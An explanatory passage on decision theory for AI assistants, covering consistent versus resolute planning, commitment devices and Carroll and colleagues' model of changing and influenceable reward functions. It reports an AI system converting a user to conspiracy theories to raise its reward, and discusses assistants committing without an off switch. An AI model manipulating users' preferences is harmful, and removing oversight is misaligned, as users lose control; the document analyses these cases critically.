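Siniscalchi keeps consequentialism, accepts that the ranking will reverse, and has the agent plan consistently. To avoid treating the agent at each date as a separate player, he starts from the agent's single initial ranking of whole decision trees, including trees that leave some choices open.

In the urn game, a tree that allows only a bet on black is worth €60 to the agent, one that allows only red is worth €30, and one that allows both is also worth €30. The agent would prefer to commit to black, but having black available alongside red adds no value, so it must expect to choose red. Siniscalchi's sophistication axiom states the general condition that removing options the agent will not choose leaves the value of the tree unchanged. With some auxiliary assumptions, he proves that an agent that meets this condition is a consistent planner, whatever its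 attitude to ambiguity and however it updates.

Ties need a separate axiom because, as Siniscalchi shows, extending the sophistication axiom to cover them would impose a form of the sure-thing principle under nearly all the standard models. The agent could then no longer prefer a known chance as it does here.

A designer could use the same idea as a test. If a program values a tree with both bets at €60, it is planning to bet on black, and the designer can check whether it does so after learning "not yellow". The test detects naive re-planning but doesn't recover the €30 that the agent loses because it cannot commit.

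The consistent planner may also refuse free news, as the impatient assistant did in the three-date tax job. Siniscalchi argues that this is less paradoxical than critics claim, because the agent refuses the news to limit its own later choices.

### Updating so that the plan survives

Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism instead. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of the probabilities in its set, choosing them so that its original plan remains best. In the game where yellow wins, the agent can keep the urns with at least 30 black balls. After "not yellow", black then has a guaranteed chance of 1/2 and red has a guaranteed chance of 1/3, so the agent bets on black as planned. In the game where yellow wins nothing, it can keep the urns with at most 30 black balls and bet on red.

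There is not always a single set of urns that works for both games, as Hanany and Klibanoff show by adding a third option. With only the two bets, an urn with exactly 30 black and 30 yellow balls works, because the agent is then indifferent between them. Now suppose that after learning that the ball is not yellow, the agent can also take a sure €54. The original plans are still the best ones before the draw. But to bet on black afterwards, the agent must believe that black has a chance of at least 0.6, which means at least 45 black balls. To bet on red in the other game, it must believe that there are at most 20 black balls.

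The agent therefore draws opposite conclusions about the same urn from the same news, depending on what yellow would have paid. This is awkward for an assistant that also has to inform its user. If she asked how likely black was, an honest answer could not depend on which bet the assistant had already planned. A designer could have the assistant report its full set of probabilities and use the reduced set only for choosing. The reduced set would then store the earlier standard, like the rule that the tax assistant could store at date 0.

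Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011) give algorithms for this method in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* and describe them as easy to implement. Hanany and Klibanoff (2009) extend the approach beyond the maxmin rule in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*. An agent using the method has to remember its original plan, its original options, or both, whereas a consequentialist agent needs only its current beliefs and the options that remain.

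### Restricting the set of probabilities

Epstein and Schneider (2003) keep both principles by requiring the agent's initial set of probabilities to be rectangular. A set is rectangular if combining any probability of the news that it allows with any probabilities that it allows after that news always gives another member of the set. The worst case for the whole plan then consists of the worst cases for its parts, so backward induction works and prior-by-prior updating never reverses a ranking.

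In the urn, the chance that the drawn ball is not yellow lies between 1/3 and 1. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the chance that it is red also lies between 1/3 and 1. A rectangular set must allow every combination of the two, so the overall chance of red ranges from 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 to 1 × 1 = 1. The agent knows that the urn contains 30 red balls, but it has to plan as if there could be anywhere from 10 to 90.

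This removes the conflict, but it badly distorts how the agent values its plans. The agent now values a plan to bet on black at zero because the plan could never win if there were 90 red balls, even though its true chance of winning is 2/3. A plan to bet on red still guarantees a 1/3 chance. The agent therefore prefers red both before and after the news, and has no reason to pay to commit in advance or to avoid the news.

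The agent could keep red at exactly 1/3 and still have a rectangular set, but only by giving up the ambiguity. The chance of red is the chance of "not yellow" multiplied by the chance of red given "not yellow". If every combination of those two numbers has to give 1/3, neither can vary, so the agent must settle on one mix of black and yellow.

Rectangular sets do less harm when no known fact links the stages of a problem. An assistant might put the chance of a new tax form at 30 to 60 per cent, and the chance that such a form would save time at 50 to 80 per cent. If it knows nothing that connects the two ranges, it has no reason to exclude any combination of values from them. In the urn, the known number of red balls does connect the ranges. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that a similar condition determines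 whether an agent can satisfy both principles in the smooth ambiguity model, another well-known model. A designer therefore can't avoid the restriction just by replacing the maxmin rule with that model.

### Which news does the agent expect?

Hill (2020) argues in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* that the conflict comes from a mistake about what dynamic consistency requires. It should apply only to the contingencies that the agent itself has in mind, because those are the ones its plan covers. His example is an investor in a drug company that is testing its only product. She knows that the product has a 1/3 chance of performing regularly, but not how the remaining 2/3 divides between good and bad performance. The problem has the same structure as the urn, with "regular" for red, "good" for black and "bad" for yellow.

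Suppose the investor thinks the company will either report whether the performance is bad or report nothing. If she learns that it isn't bad, she will prefer to bet on regular performance. If she learns nothing, she will prefer the bet on good or bad performance, which has a known 2/3 chance of winning. Because her preference depends on what she learns, dynamic consistency doesn't determine which bet she should prefer beforehand. Hill gives a set of probabilities for which she has Ellsberg's preferences and satisfies both principles.

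This reply seems to fail if the company has promised to report only whether the performance is bad. Hill proves that a dynamically consistent agent who actually expects exactly that report must have a rectangular set. An investor with Ellsberg's preferences does not have one, so Hill concludes that she must be expecting something else. An analyst who finds such preferences should recheck the model.

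Hill's reply works better for a human investor than for a program whose designer decides what information it will receive. In the urn game, the agent knows it will learn only whether the ball is yellow. Hill's condition then requires a rectangular set, so the agent has to give up either the known number of red balls or the ambiguity. The reply is more useful for an assistant that doesn't know which notices will arrive, because its designer would have to model those possibilities anyway.

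He also argues that an agent averse to ambiguity refuses free information only if it would replace something the agent otherwise expected to learn. Suppose the investor expects to hear whether the performance is regular and can choose to hear whether it is bad. If the second report comes in addition to the first, she never loses by accepting it. If it replaces the first, her chance of regular performance in Hill's example changes from exactly 1/3 to anything between 13 and 80 per cent, and she may refuse.

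The agent's beliefs change as soon as she agrees to hear a report, before it arrives. Hill considers this natural, because what she believes now should fit what she expects to believe later. It is harder to accept for the urn, where the number of red balls is known, because the agent learns nothing about that number by agreeing to hear whether the ball is yellow.

### How people respond

In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) tested both principles on 157 participants in Rotterdam. A bag held 100 odd-numbered and 100 even-numbered cards. Each group had 33 red cards and 67 blue or yellow cards, in an unknown mix that was the same for both groups. For a prize of €10, participants chose one colour to bet on if the drawn card was odd and one if it was even. They then learned whether the card was odd or even and chose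 again.

Betting on blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones wins with 67 of the 200 cards, whatever the mix of blue and yellow. Betting on red for both wins with 66. But once participants learn that the card is odd, blue has an unknown chance of winning, while red still has a 33 in 100 chance. A participant averse to ambiguity who chose blue and yellow would have to stay with blue to be dynamically consistent. If she preferred red in a separate test without the earlier stage, she would have to switch to red to satisfy consequentialism.

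That separate test classified 66 participants as neutral to ambiguity and 51 as averse to it. Among the averse participants, 47 per cent violated dynamic consistency and 26 per cent violated consequentialism, compared with 21 per cent for each among the neutral participants. The pattern is clearer for the 22 averse participants who first chose a combination of blue and yellow. Seventeen switched to red, and only four kept to their plan.

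Another 43 participants chose red for both kinds of card, although this gave them one fewer winning card. They could then keep to red after the news, so they look dynamically consistent even though they never faced the conflict. If we don't count them as consistent, the share of consistent participants falls from 66 to 39 per cent, and it is only 18 per cent among the averse. Bleichrodt and colleagues compare these shares with the 32 and 15 per cent found in an earlier experiment by Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort, in which participants only imagined the news.

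The Rotterdam participants didn't know they would choose a second time, so the experiment can't show whether those who switched were naive. A consistent planner might also have switched, since she wouldn't have known to plan for the second choice. The stakes were also low, since choosing red instead of a combination of blue and yellow lowered the expected prize by only 5 cents.

In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the types directly. They gave 116 economics students in Bari 35 problems each and paid half the students according to their choices. In each problem, a student divided 40 units of money between left and right. A random move then selected one side, the student divided the money on that side again, and a second random move determined the payout. The experimenters showed students moving squares in two colours, whose proportions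 matched the probabilities, instead of stating the probabilities.

Caferra and colleagues fitted four models to each student's choices and chose the best match. The myopic type treats each stage as if it were the last, which is even more short-sighted than a naive re-planner. The resolute type carries out a precommitted plan, the sophisticated type plans consistently, and the expected-utility type uses single probabilities and so never faces a conflict. They also ran the method on 40 sets of simulated choices for each type to see how often it identified the right type.

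| Type | Paid students | Unpaid students | Simulated cases identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 3 | 5 | 100% |
| Resolute | 21 | 14 | 68% |
| Sophisticated | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Expected utility | 33 | 39 | 50% |

The method labelled 21 of the paid students resolute and only one sophisticated, but some or all of the 21 may have been expected-utility types. In the simulations, it misclassified 38 per cent of expected-utility types as resolute. At that rate, if all 55 paid students who weren't myopic had been expected-utility types, it would still have labelled about 21 of them resolute. It would also have labelled about seven sophisticated, rather than one, so the simulations are not an exact guide to the real data.

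The fitted models give another reason to doubt that the students were resolute. An expected-utility maximiser chooses the same allocations whether she plans resolutely or works backwards, so the resolute and expected-utility models should fit almost equally well when the estimated ambiguity is close to zero. But for several students with such estimates, one model fits much better than the other. The resolute model's four estimated parameters are also identical for at least 20 students, which suggests that the fitting procedure sometimes stopped at its starting values. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people are resolute. Its finding that few students were myopic is more reliable, because the method never confused that type with another in the simulations.

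The switch to red in Rotterdam is the most useful finding for a designer. A user who is averse to ambiguity may approve a plan and then want a different action after news that the plan already covered, so her approval doesn't show what she will want later. Her switch doesn't show that the plan was a mistake either, since she might have chosen to be bound to it had she foreseen the switch. Whether she would have been right to bind herself is a question about resolute choice, and counting how many people are of each type can't answer it. Before the news arrives, an assistant could ask her whether to fix the choice or leave it open, and tell her what each option would guarantee. It should not assume that she is averse to ambiguity, because 42 per cent of the Rotterdam participants were neutral when avoiding ambiguity meant giving up 5 cents.

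## When is it better to commit to a fixed plan?

A user who expects that she will later want to switch bets may prefer an assistant that holds her to the original one. A consistent planner cannot do this, because it considers only plans that it would still follow later without being forced to. This restriction can lead to worse results when the agent's standards at different times conflict, when other people act on what they expect the agent to do, or when replanning takes time the agent needs to carry out the old plan.

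### A plan that every date's standard ranks lower

Suppose that in the tax job the papers arrive too late for the user to do the work at date 1. She can do it at date 2 in 6 hours or at date 3 in 10. At date 1 the assistant can also book a session with an accountant for date 2, which takes 7 hours of her time and which nobody can cancel. With b = 0.5, the weights are these:

| Outcome | Hours | Weight at date 1 | Weight at date 2 |
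|---|---|---|---|
| User does the job at date 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Session with the accountant at date 2 | 7 | 3.5 | 7 |
| User does the job at date 3 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The consistent planner works backwards. Without a booking, it would put the job off at date 2, since 5 is less than 6. Not booking therefore has a weight of 5 at date 1, while booking the accountant has a weight of 3.5, so the planner books the accountant and the user spends 7 hours. She could have finished in 6 hours on the same day, which would have been better by the standards of both date 1 (3 against 3.5) and date 2 (6 against 7).

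A plan is dominated when another available plan is better by every standard that matters. He and Zhou's objection that there is no common criterion for ranking plans does not apply to a dominated plan, because it is worse by the standards of both dates.

Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives an example in which the consistent planner does worse whatever happens. It uses Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent can take a bet now or wait for the toss of a fair coin. If it waits, it chooses between betting on red and black after heads, or between red and yellow after tails. Jaffray's small bonus is set at €1 here. A winning bet on red pays €100, and a bet on black or on yellow pays €2 in any case, plus €100 if it wins. The bet available now pays €1 in any case, plus €100 if the coin lands heads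 and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow.

The bet available now has exactly a 1/3 chance of winning, because the coin cancels out the unknown mix, so it is worth €34.33. After the toss, a maxmin agent would choose red, which guarantees €33.33, over black or yellow, which guarantee only €2. The consistent planner therefore values waiting at €33.33 and takes the bet now. But an agent that waited, then bet on black after heads and on yellow after tails, would win in the same cases and receive €1 more every time.

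Zhang (2023), in *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?*, proves that a plan can be dominated even if it is the only consistent one. In his example, an agent chooses a number between −1 and 1 at every instant. The penalty at each instant is the current number times the total of all later numbers, times a weight that switches between 1 and 6. In continuous time, a plan is consistent if the agent can't gain by deviating from it for a very short time. If the agent will choose zero afterwards, briefly choosing other numbers while the weight stays the same can't bring the total penalty below zero. Choosing zero throughout is therefore a consistent plan, with a total penalty of zero, and Zhang shows that it is the only one.

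Suppose the agent chooses 1 while the weight is 1, and −1 while the weight is 6. The periods with a weight of 6 are short enough that the total of later numbers stays positive, so the penalty in these periods is large and negative. This more than offsets the small positive penalty in the other periods. The plan is therefore better than the consistent one when judged from any moment before the end.

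The result is slightly weaker in a problem with separate dates. At the last decision date, the agent picks whatever it ranks highest in the situation it has reached, so it can't strictly prefer another plan from there. Zhang notes that it still can at every earlier date. The tax job fits this pattern. At date 2 the assistant would rather have the 6-hour job than the accountant, but if it reaches date 2 without a booking, it would rather postpone than choose either.

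Naive re-planning can also produce a dominated plan, so none of this is a reason to prefer it. In another of Zhang's examples, a different plan would cut the naive agent's penalty by a sixth, whichever date the penalty is counted from. A precommitted plan can't be dominated in this way, because no other plan beats it by the standard of the first date.

### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that an agent can avoid such losses by being resolute. Jaffray quotes him as saying that such an agent reaches "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". In the tax job, a resolute assistant does not book the accountant, and at date 2 it has the user do the 6 hours of work as planned. A precommitted planner would do the same here, but resolute choice is broader. A precommitted planner follows only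 the standard of the first date, whereas a resolute agent may compromise between the standards of different dates.

Jaffray developed several procedures for finding such a compromise. In the least demanding one, the agent plans consistently using only actions that belong to at least one undominated plan. The agent will never pay to return to an earlier position or to avoid information, but Jaffray shows that it can still end up with a dominated plan.

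This procedure can also lead to a worse outcome. In the tax job, it rules out only the accountant, because doing the job at date 2 is better by both standards. The assistant then waits at date 1 and postpones at date 2, so the user spends 10 hours. By the standard of date 1, this is worse than the 7 hours with the accountant, who would have prevented the delay.

A stronger procedure always produces an undominated plan. The agent first lists several undominated plans. To find each one, it assigns probabilities to the possible events and uses ordinary backward induction to find the plan with the highest expected gain. It repeats this with other probabilities to find more plans. The agent then works back from the end of the problem. At each decision, it chooses the continuation it likes best by the standard that applies at that date, considering only continuations that belong to a plan on the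 list.

Jaffray considers it unrealistic to expect an agent to give up an unlimited amount of value later for the sake of such a plan. He therefore adds a version that limits how much the agent will give up relative to the best continuation it knows it can enforce. In the tax job, doing the work at date 2 means accepting a weight of 6 instead of 5. If the limit is 1 or more, the assistant can leave the accountant unbooked and do the job. If the limit is 0.5, the compromise fails and the assistant books the accountant.

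One objection is that the agent has no reason to give up anything at date 2, because the time for booking has passed and postponing is now better by its own standard. Jaffray acknowledges this objection and grants that game theory supports the consistent plan as the credible solution. He replies that the agent's interests at different dates overlap, and that the agent can't hide its intentions from itself. The assistant would know at date 1 if it was going to postpone, and would book the accountant. This gives it a reason at date 1 to want to be resolute, but no reason to do the job at date 2, when it can no longer make the booking.

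Repetition can provide that reason. Suppose the job comes up every year, and once the assistant has postponed it, it will book the accountant in every later year. Postponing lowers the weight by 1 this year but adds an hour with a weight of 0.5 in each later year. If there are at least three more years, postponing is worse even by the standard of date 2. However, this reasoning fails if the assistant knows which year is the last. It will postpone in that year if it can, so it will book the accountant then whatever happened before. Postponing in the year before therefore adds no later hours, and the same argument applies to each earlier year, back to the first. If there is no known last year, doing the job on time can be part of a consistent plan.

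The objection is weaker against a program than against a person. Jaffray questions whether resolute choice is psychologically feasible, but a designer can make a program carry out a stored plan at date 2. Zhang also points out that players in an ordinary game may fail to cooperate because they distrust each other, whereas an agent has no such reason to distrust its own future decisions. The objection applies again if the user shares the assistant's changing standard and can overrule the assistant at date 2.

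### When other people respond to the plan

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that a government may do better by following a fixed rule than by choosing the best policy at each date, even if its goals never change. One of their examples is building on a flood plain. To put numbers on it, suppose 100 households are deciding together whether to build there. They would gain €2 million compared with building elsewhere, but without flood defences they would expect €5 million of damage. Defences would cost taxpayers €3 million.

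If the government commits to never building defences, the households stay away, and nobody gains or loses. If the government decides later, it will build defences once the houses are there, because €3 million is less than €5 million. The households foresee this and build the houses. They gain €2 million and taxpayers pay €3 million, so society loses €1 million.

The government wants the highest total for society at every stage. Bellman's principle of optimality fails here because the households' first decision depends on what they expect the government to do later. Refusing to build defences is useful at the start because it keeps people away. Once the houses are there, refusing no longer has this effect, so the government has no reason to keep doing it.

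However, a rule works only if people believe it. *Being serious about non-commitment* points out that successive governments will disagree about the best policy even if they value outcomes the same way. A government that can't bind its successors can therefore count only on an equilibrium policy, meaning one that each successor will want to carry out. Announcing a rule that nobody believes can be worse than having no rule. If the households build anyway and the government then keeps its word, society loses €3 million instead of €1 million.

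An assistant is in a similar position if somebody has to act first, based on what they expect it to do. Suppose a joiner agrees to make a fitted bookcase for €800. The bookcase will cost him €600 to make, and is worth €1,000 to the user but only €100 to anybody else. Once it is finished, an assistant that looks for the best continuation could offer him €150, which is more than he could get elsewhere. If the joiner expects this, he won't start. If the assistant can't go back on the agreed price, he and the user each gain €200.

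An enforceable contract may already be enough to reassure the joiner. Committing the assistant matters more when going to court would cost more than the job is worth, or when the contract can't cover everything. The joiner must also be able to check the commitment, since a private intention to pay doesn't change what he expects.

Commitment can also harm the user in bargaining. If a seller learns that the user's assistant must accept any price up to €1,000, he will ask for €1,000. Two assistants that have each committed to holding out for most of the gain will not reach a deal. This argument for commitment does not apply where nobody responds to the plan. In the tax job, for example, the user loses receipts at the same rate whatever anyone expects the assistant to do.

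### When deliberation takes time

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman gave a different reason for sticking to plans. People and machines have limited time to think, so they can't keep reconsidering everything. Cariani explains in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that Bratman treats an intention as a commitment that shapes later thinking. Someone who intends to cook pasta on Saturday starts thinking about how to get the ingredients, and can ignore options that are unrelated to the meal or conflict with it. She can leave details open, such as how much cheese to buy.

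Intentions must also be open to change. In Cariani's example, someone has bought train tickets and booked a hotel to see a Broadway musical when she hears that a favourite artist will be playing near home. She may want to reconsider. According to Bratman, whether people reconsider usually depends on habit rather than deliberation, and such a habit is reasonable if it has good consequences overall.

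In 1988, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned this account into a design for a planning program, later called IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture). The program stores its beliefs, its desires, its current plans and a library of plans it knows. It considers an option in three steps:

1. A filter discards the option if it is incompatible with the current plans.
2. A filter override can rescue a discarded option that looks promising.
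3. Deliberation compares the options that remain and chooses one.

The override only makes the program reconsider its plan, which it may still decide to keep. The override has to take less computation than deliberation, or the program might as well deliberate about everything. The override will make mistakes, because if a quick test could always predict the result of deliberation, the program would not need to deliberate.

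Pollack and Marc Ringuette tested this design in 1990 in Tileworld, a simulated grid with obstacles in which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes. New holes appear at random. In one version, the agent deliberates by dividing a hole's points by a measure of the walking involved, which is the agent's distance from the hole plus twice the distance from the hole to each tile needed to fill it. The simpler override triggers deliberation if a new hole is worth over v points more than the current one, where the designer chooses v.

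Suppose v is 3 and the agent is heading for a hole worth 8 points. The hole is 2 steps away and needs one tile, which is 1 step from the hole, so its score is 8/(2 + 2) = 2. A hole worth 12 points then appears 4 steps away and needs two tiles, 1 and 3 steps from it. The difference of 4 points triggers the override, but the new hole scores only 12/(4 + 2 + 6) = 1, so the agent keeps its plan and has wasted the time it spent deliberating. Suppose instead that the new hole is worth 9 points and is 1 step away, with the one tile it needs 1 step from it. It scores 9/(1 + 2) = 3, which makes it the better choice, but the difference of 1 point does not trigger the override.

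In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff ran simulations in a simplified Tileworld with agents that reconsider at fixed intervals. The cautious agent deliberates at every clock tick, the bold agent deliberates only after carrying out its current intention, and a third type deliberates after a set number of ticks. Cariani reports that the bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because it didn't waste time, while the cautious agent did best when the world changed very fast.

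Suppose an agent needs ten moves to reach a hole and fill it, and the hole has a fixed chance of disappearing during each move. Deliberating takes a tenth as long as a move. A bold agent deliberates once and makes all ten moves, even if the hole has gone. A cautious agent deliberates before every move and switches to another hole when it notices that the first has gone. Both are equally likely to succeed on each attempt, so the agent that spends less time per attempt fills more holes.

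| Chance per move that the hole disappears | Bold agent's time per attempt, in moves | Cautious agent's average time per attempt, in moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| 2% | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 10.1 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 10.1 | 3.6 |

The two agents do about equally well when the chance is 2 per cent. At 10 per cent, the cautious agent fills about 40 per cent more holes. But if deliberating took as long as a move, the bold agent would still be ahead at 10 per cent, taking 11 moves per attempt to the cautious agent's 13. A designer therefore needs to know how fast the world changes and how long the agent takes to deliberate.

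### A cheap test for reopening a decision

Cariani objects that a fixed interval ignores what has changed. Pollack and Ringuette's override responds to changes, but it applies only to a game with points. Comparing the overall value of the two options would work for any task, but deliberation does roughly the same thing, so the test would save little computation. He also rejects a proposal by Martijn Schut and colleagues, in which the agent compares its distance from the current hole with its average distance from any location divided by the number of new holes. He argues that these quantities are fairly arbitrary stand-ins for the value of carrying on and the value of deliberating.

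Cariani's own test looks at separate features that affect an option's value and that the agent can check at little or no cost. The agent reopens a decision if, for at least one such feature i,

d(i, alternative) − d(i, current plan) > threshold(i)

where d measures how good the option is in that respect. Each feature has its own threshold. In Tileworld, a new hole could trigger the test by being worth many more points or by being much closer. The agent applies the test only to options that answer a question it has already settled, such as which hole to fill next. It deals with new questions in its ordinary planning.

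The test could also protect an assistant from naive re-planning. In the earlier example that began at date 0, the naive re-planner planned to do the tax job at date 1, when it would take 4 hours. It abandoned that plan when it learned that the job would take 9 hours at date 3 instead of 10. An assistant that reopens the decision only if another date would save at least 2 hours would keep to the plan, because 9 hours is more than 4. It would reopen the decision if the job would take only 1 hour at date 3, saving 3 hours.

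This works because the test compares hours, which mean the same at every date. Comparing discounted weights would bring back the conflict between dates. But the test can miss a change that is hard to see, such as a request for certified copies in a form the assistant hasn't read. An agent with many features to compare might also reopen its decisions too often, since almost any alternative is better in some respect. Cariani calls for comparisons in simulations but has not tested his proposal this way.

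Deliberation takes time, so an agent has reason not to reconsider its plan until something relevant changes. A consistent planner loses nothing by waiting, since recomputing would only lead it back to the same plan. An agent with a precommitted plan benefits more from waiting, because needless re-evaluation could make it abandon the plan.

### Can software commit itself?

The case for consistent planning assumes that commitment devices may be unavailable or useless. They often are for people, but a designer can store a plan in a program and deny the program permission to change it. *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents* (2021) considers a planner who invests on behalf of several people, and argues that commitment is comparatively plausible here because the planner could write the strategy into a contract with them at the start.

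Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that people often rely on others to hold them to their plans, and that an AI assistant could play a similar role. They write that, unlike a person, an assistant can credibly commit to carrying out a plan, assuming the user can't switch it off. They make this assumption to set aside problems of self-control in their analysis, and do not propose removing the off switch.

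The condition is necessary because the user may want to abandon the plan herself. In the tax job, suppose the assistant is committed to doing the work at date 2, whatever its standard is by then. If the user discounts as the assistant was built to, she would rather postpone, since 5 is less than 6, and she can switch the assistant off. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar conflict, in which Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction. Even if she couldn't switch it off, she could order the food herself. To hold her to her plan, the designer would have to restrict what she can do as well as what the assistant does.

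Taking away the switch is risky. Committing to date 2 saves the user 4 hours compared with leaving the tax job until date 3. Suppose an event outside the assistant's model could make the plan take 40 extra hours, which she could avoid if she were able to stop it. If all hours count equally, the commitment is worth making only if the chance of such an event is below 10 per cent. That chance is hard to estimate because the model leaves out such events.

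The switch also protects her from faults unrelated to the tax job. An assistant that handles her mail and savings might misread an instruction or pay the wrong person, and without the switch she could not stop it. She may also have good reasons for changing her mind. Full commitment is therefore easier to justify for a narrow task with a limited possible loss, such as a monthly transfer to a savings account, than for an assistant with broad powers.

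### Partial commitments

A commitment only needs to be strong enough to outweigh the temptation to break it. At date 2, doing the tax job has a weight of 6 and postponing it has a weight of 5, so the user would rather postpone. Suppose she can release the assistant from its plan at any time, but doing so immediately takes an hour and a half of her time. Postponing then has a weight of 1.5 + 5 = 6.5, so she does the job. If the job unexpectedly takes 46 hours at date 2, she will spend the hour and a half to release the assistant.

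The user must make this effort immediately, because she would count later effort at only half its size. The designer also needs a good estimate of her impatience. If her b is 0.3 instead of 0.5, she counts postponing the job as 3 hours, and having to release the assistant first raises that only to 4.5. She would then break the commitment and still spend 10 hours on the job later.

A notice period can work without that drawback. Suppose a release from the plan takes effect one date after the user asks for it. To postpone the job at date 2, she would have to ask at date 1, when doing it at date 2 has a weight of 3 and doing it at date 3 has a weight of 5, so she doesn't ask. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives extra weight only to the present, so one date's notice removes the temptation completely. She can still change a plan for reasons that will still matter to her at the next date, but she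 can't get out immediately in an emergency.

Exit conditions can cover emergencies. For example, the commitment might end if the job would take more than 12 hours at date 2. This condition covers any cause of a long delay, even an unforeseen one, as long as the assistant can tell how long the job will take. Exit conditions should refer to facts that don't depend on when the assistant judges them. A condition such as "unless it would be better to wait" would be useless, because waiting always looks better to the assistant at date 2.

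An agent can also commit only until the next review date. *Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2024) models an investor who can commit to a strategy for one period at a time and plans consistently between periods. In the ten-period investment example, the consistent plan scores 1.25 and the precommitted plan scores 4.16. An agent that committed for two periods at a time would score 1.41, and one that committed for five would score 2.05. Longer commitments therefore recover some of the score lost through consistent planning, but they also keep an outdated plan in place for longer. The conflict between one review and the next remains, and if there is no final review, there may again be several consistent plans.

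Who should be able to release the assistant from a commitment depends on whom the commitment protects. If it protects the user from her own impatience, as in the tax job, she should be able to end it, after a notice period if necessary. If it reassures the joiner, he should have to agree to end it, since a promise that she can cancel alone gives him no security. She could reassure him and still be able to switch the assistant off by depositing the €800 with a third party, who would pay him when he delivers the bookcase.

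## Whose judgement should the agent follow when the person's preferences change?

An assistant that can hold its user to a plan must still decide whether it should. Carroll and colleagues raise this question with the case of Alice. Because of her health problems, she told her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food, but she later told it to order her fast food anyway.

Suppose she gives the first instruction on Monday and the second on Friday evening. If the assistant refuses on Friday, she cooks something healthy. The assistant could also order a healthy ready meal on Monday, so that it is in her fridge by Friday. These scores show how good Alice considers each dinner on the two days:

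| Friday's dinner | Judged on Monday | Judged on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooks | 4 | 2 |
| Ready meal ordered on Monday | 3 | 4 |
| Fast food | 0 | 5 |

If the ready meal is already in the fridge, ordering fast food wastes that meal, which lowers Friday's score for fast food from 5 to 3.

The precommitted planner goes by Monday's scores and refuses to order the fast food on Friday. The naive planner also intends to refuse, so it orders nothing on Monday, but on Friday it goes by Alice's new scores and orders the fast food. The consistent planner foresees on Monday that it would do the same, so it orders the ready meal, which Alice will still prefer on Friday (4 against 3).

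Friday's ranking of the three dinners is the reverse of Monday's. The consistent planner's dinner ranks second on both days, but only because a ready meal was available. Otherwise, this planner would order the fast food too. Consistent planning correctly predicts what Alice will want on Friday, but it doesn't show that the assistant should give it to her. The designer decided that the assistant should do so by making it use Friday's scores on Friday. If it used Monday's scores on both days, refusing would also be a consistent plan, because the assistant would have no reason to deviate from it.

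It matters why Alice changed her mind. If her doctor told her on Thursday that she can eat what she likes, she is responding to news that she would have wanted the assistant to take into account even on Monday. She may instead be hungry and tempted, or have decided during the week that she worries too much about her health. Carroll and colleagues note that current methods that use people's feedback to learn what they want don't distinguish between these causes. They therefore use "cognitive state" to mean everything in a person that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, although they think a change of belief alone should generally not count as a change in what she wants.

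### A model in which preferences can change

The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which adds a set of cognitive states and gives each its own reward function. An action can change the person's cognitive state as well as the outside world. Each reward function scores every possible step, including steps taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. The model can therefore represent what Alice thinks on Monday about Friday's dinner.

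A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state if it earns the highest expected total reward, using that state's reward function at every step. A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Bob's rewards depend on his cognitive state:

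| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him such material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. As a conspiracy theorist, he wants the system to always show it to him, even if he stops believing it. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

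A designer could treat Bob's cognitive state as part of the ordinary state instead of using the extension. This helps the system predict how Bob will change, but the designer still has to choose which of Bob's standards to use when evaluating each step. The obvious choice is the standard he has at that step. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories then gives a total reward of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing gives 30, so the system converts him. Over two steps, converting him gives 0 and doing nothing gives 20, so the system leaves him alone.

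Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she rates it at 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people would side with the energetic Diana but with the natural Bob. No formula that uses only the numbers can match both judgements, since the numbers are identical. A fuller description might distinguish the two cases, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant from users in practice.

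### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give such a system:

| Objective | Whose preferences it serves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each step, for that step | Rewards the system for making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end, for all steps | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
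| Initial reward | The user's at the start, for all steps | Can lock in early preferences or make her unhappy later |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each step without the system | Can't help her improve on them, and may still change her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each step, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often permits little except doing nothing |
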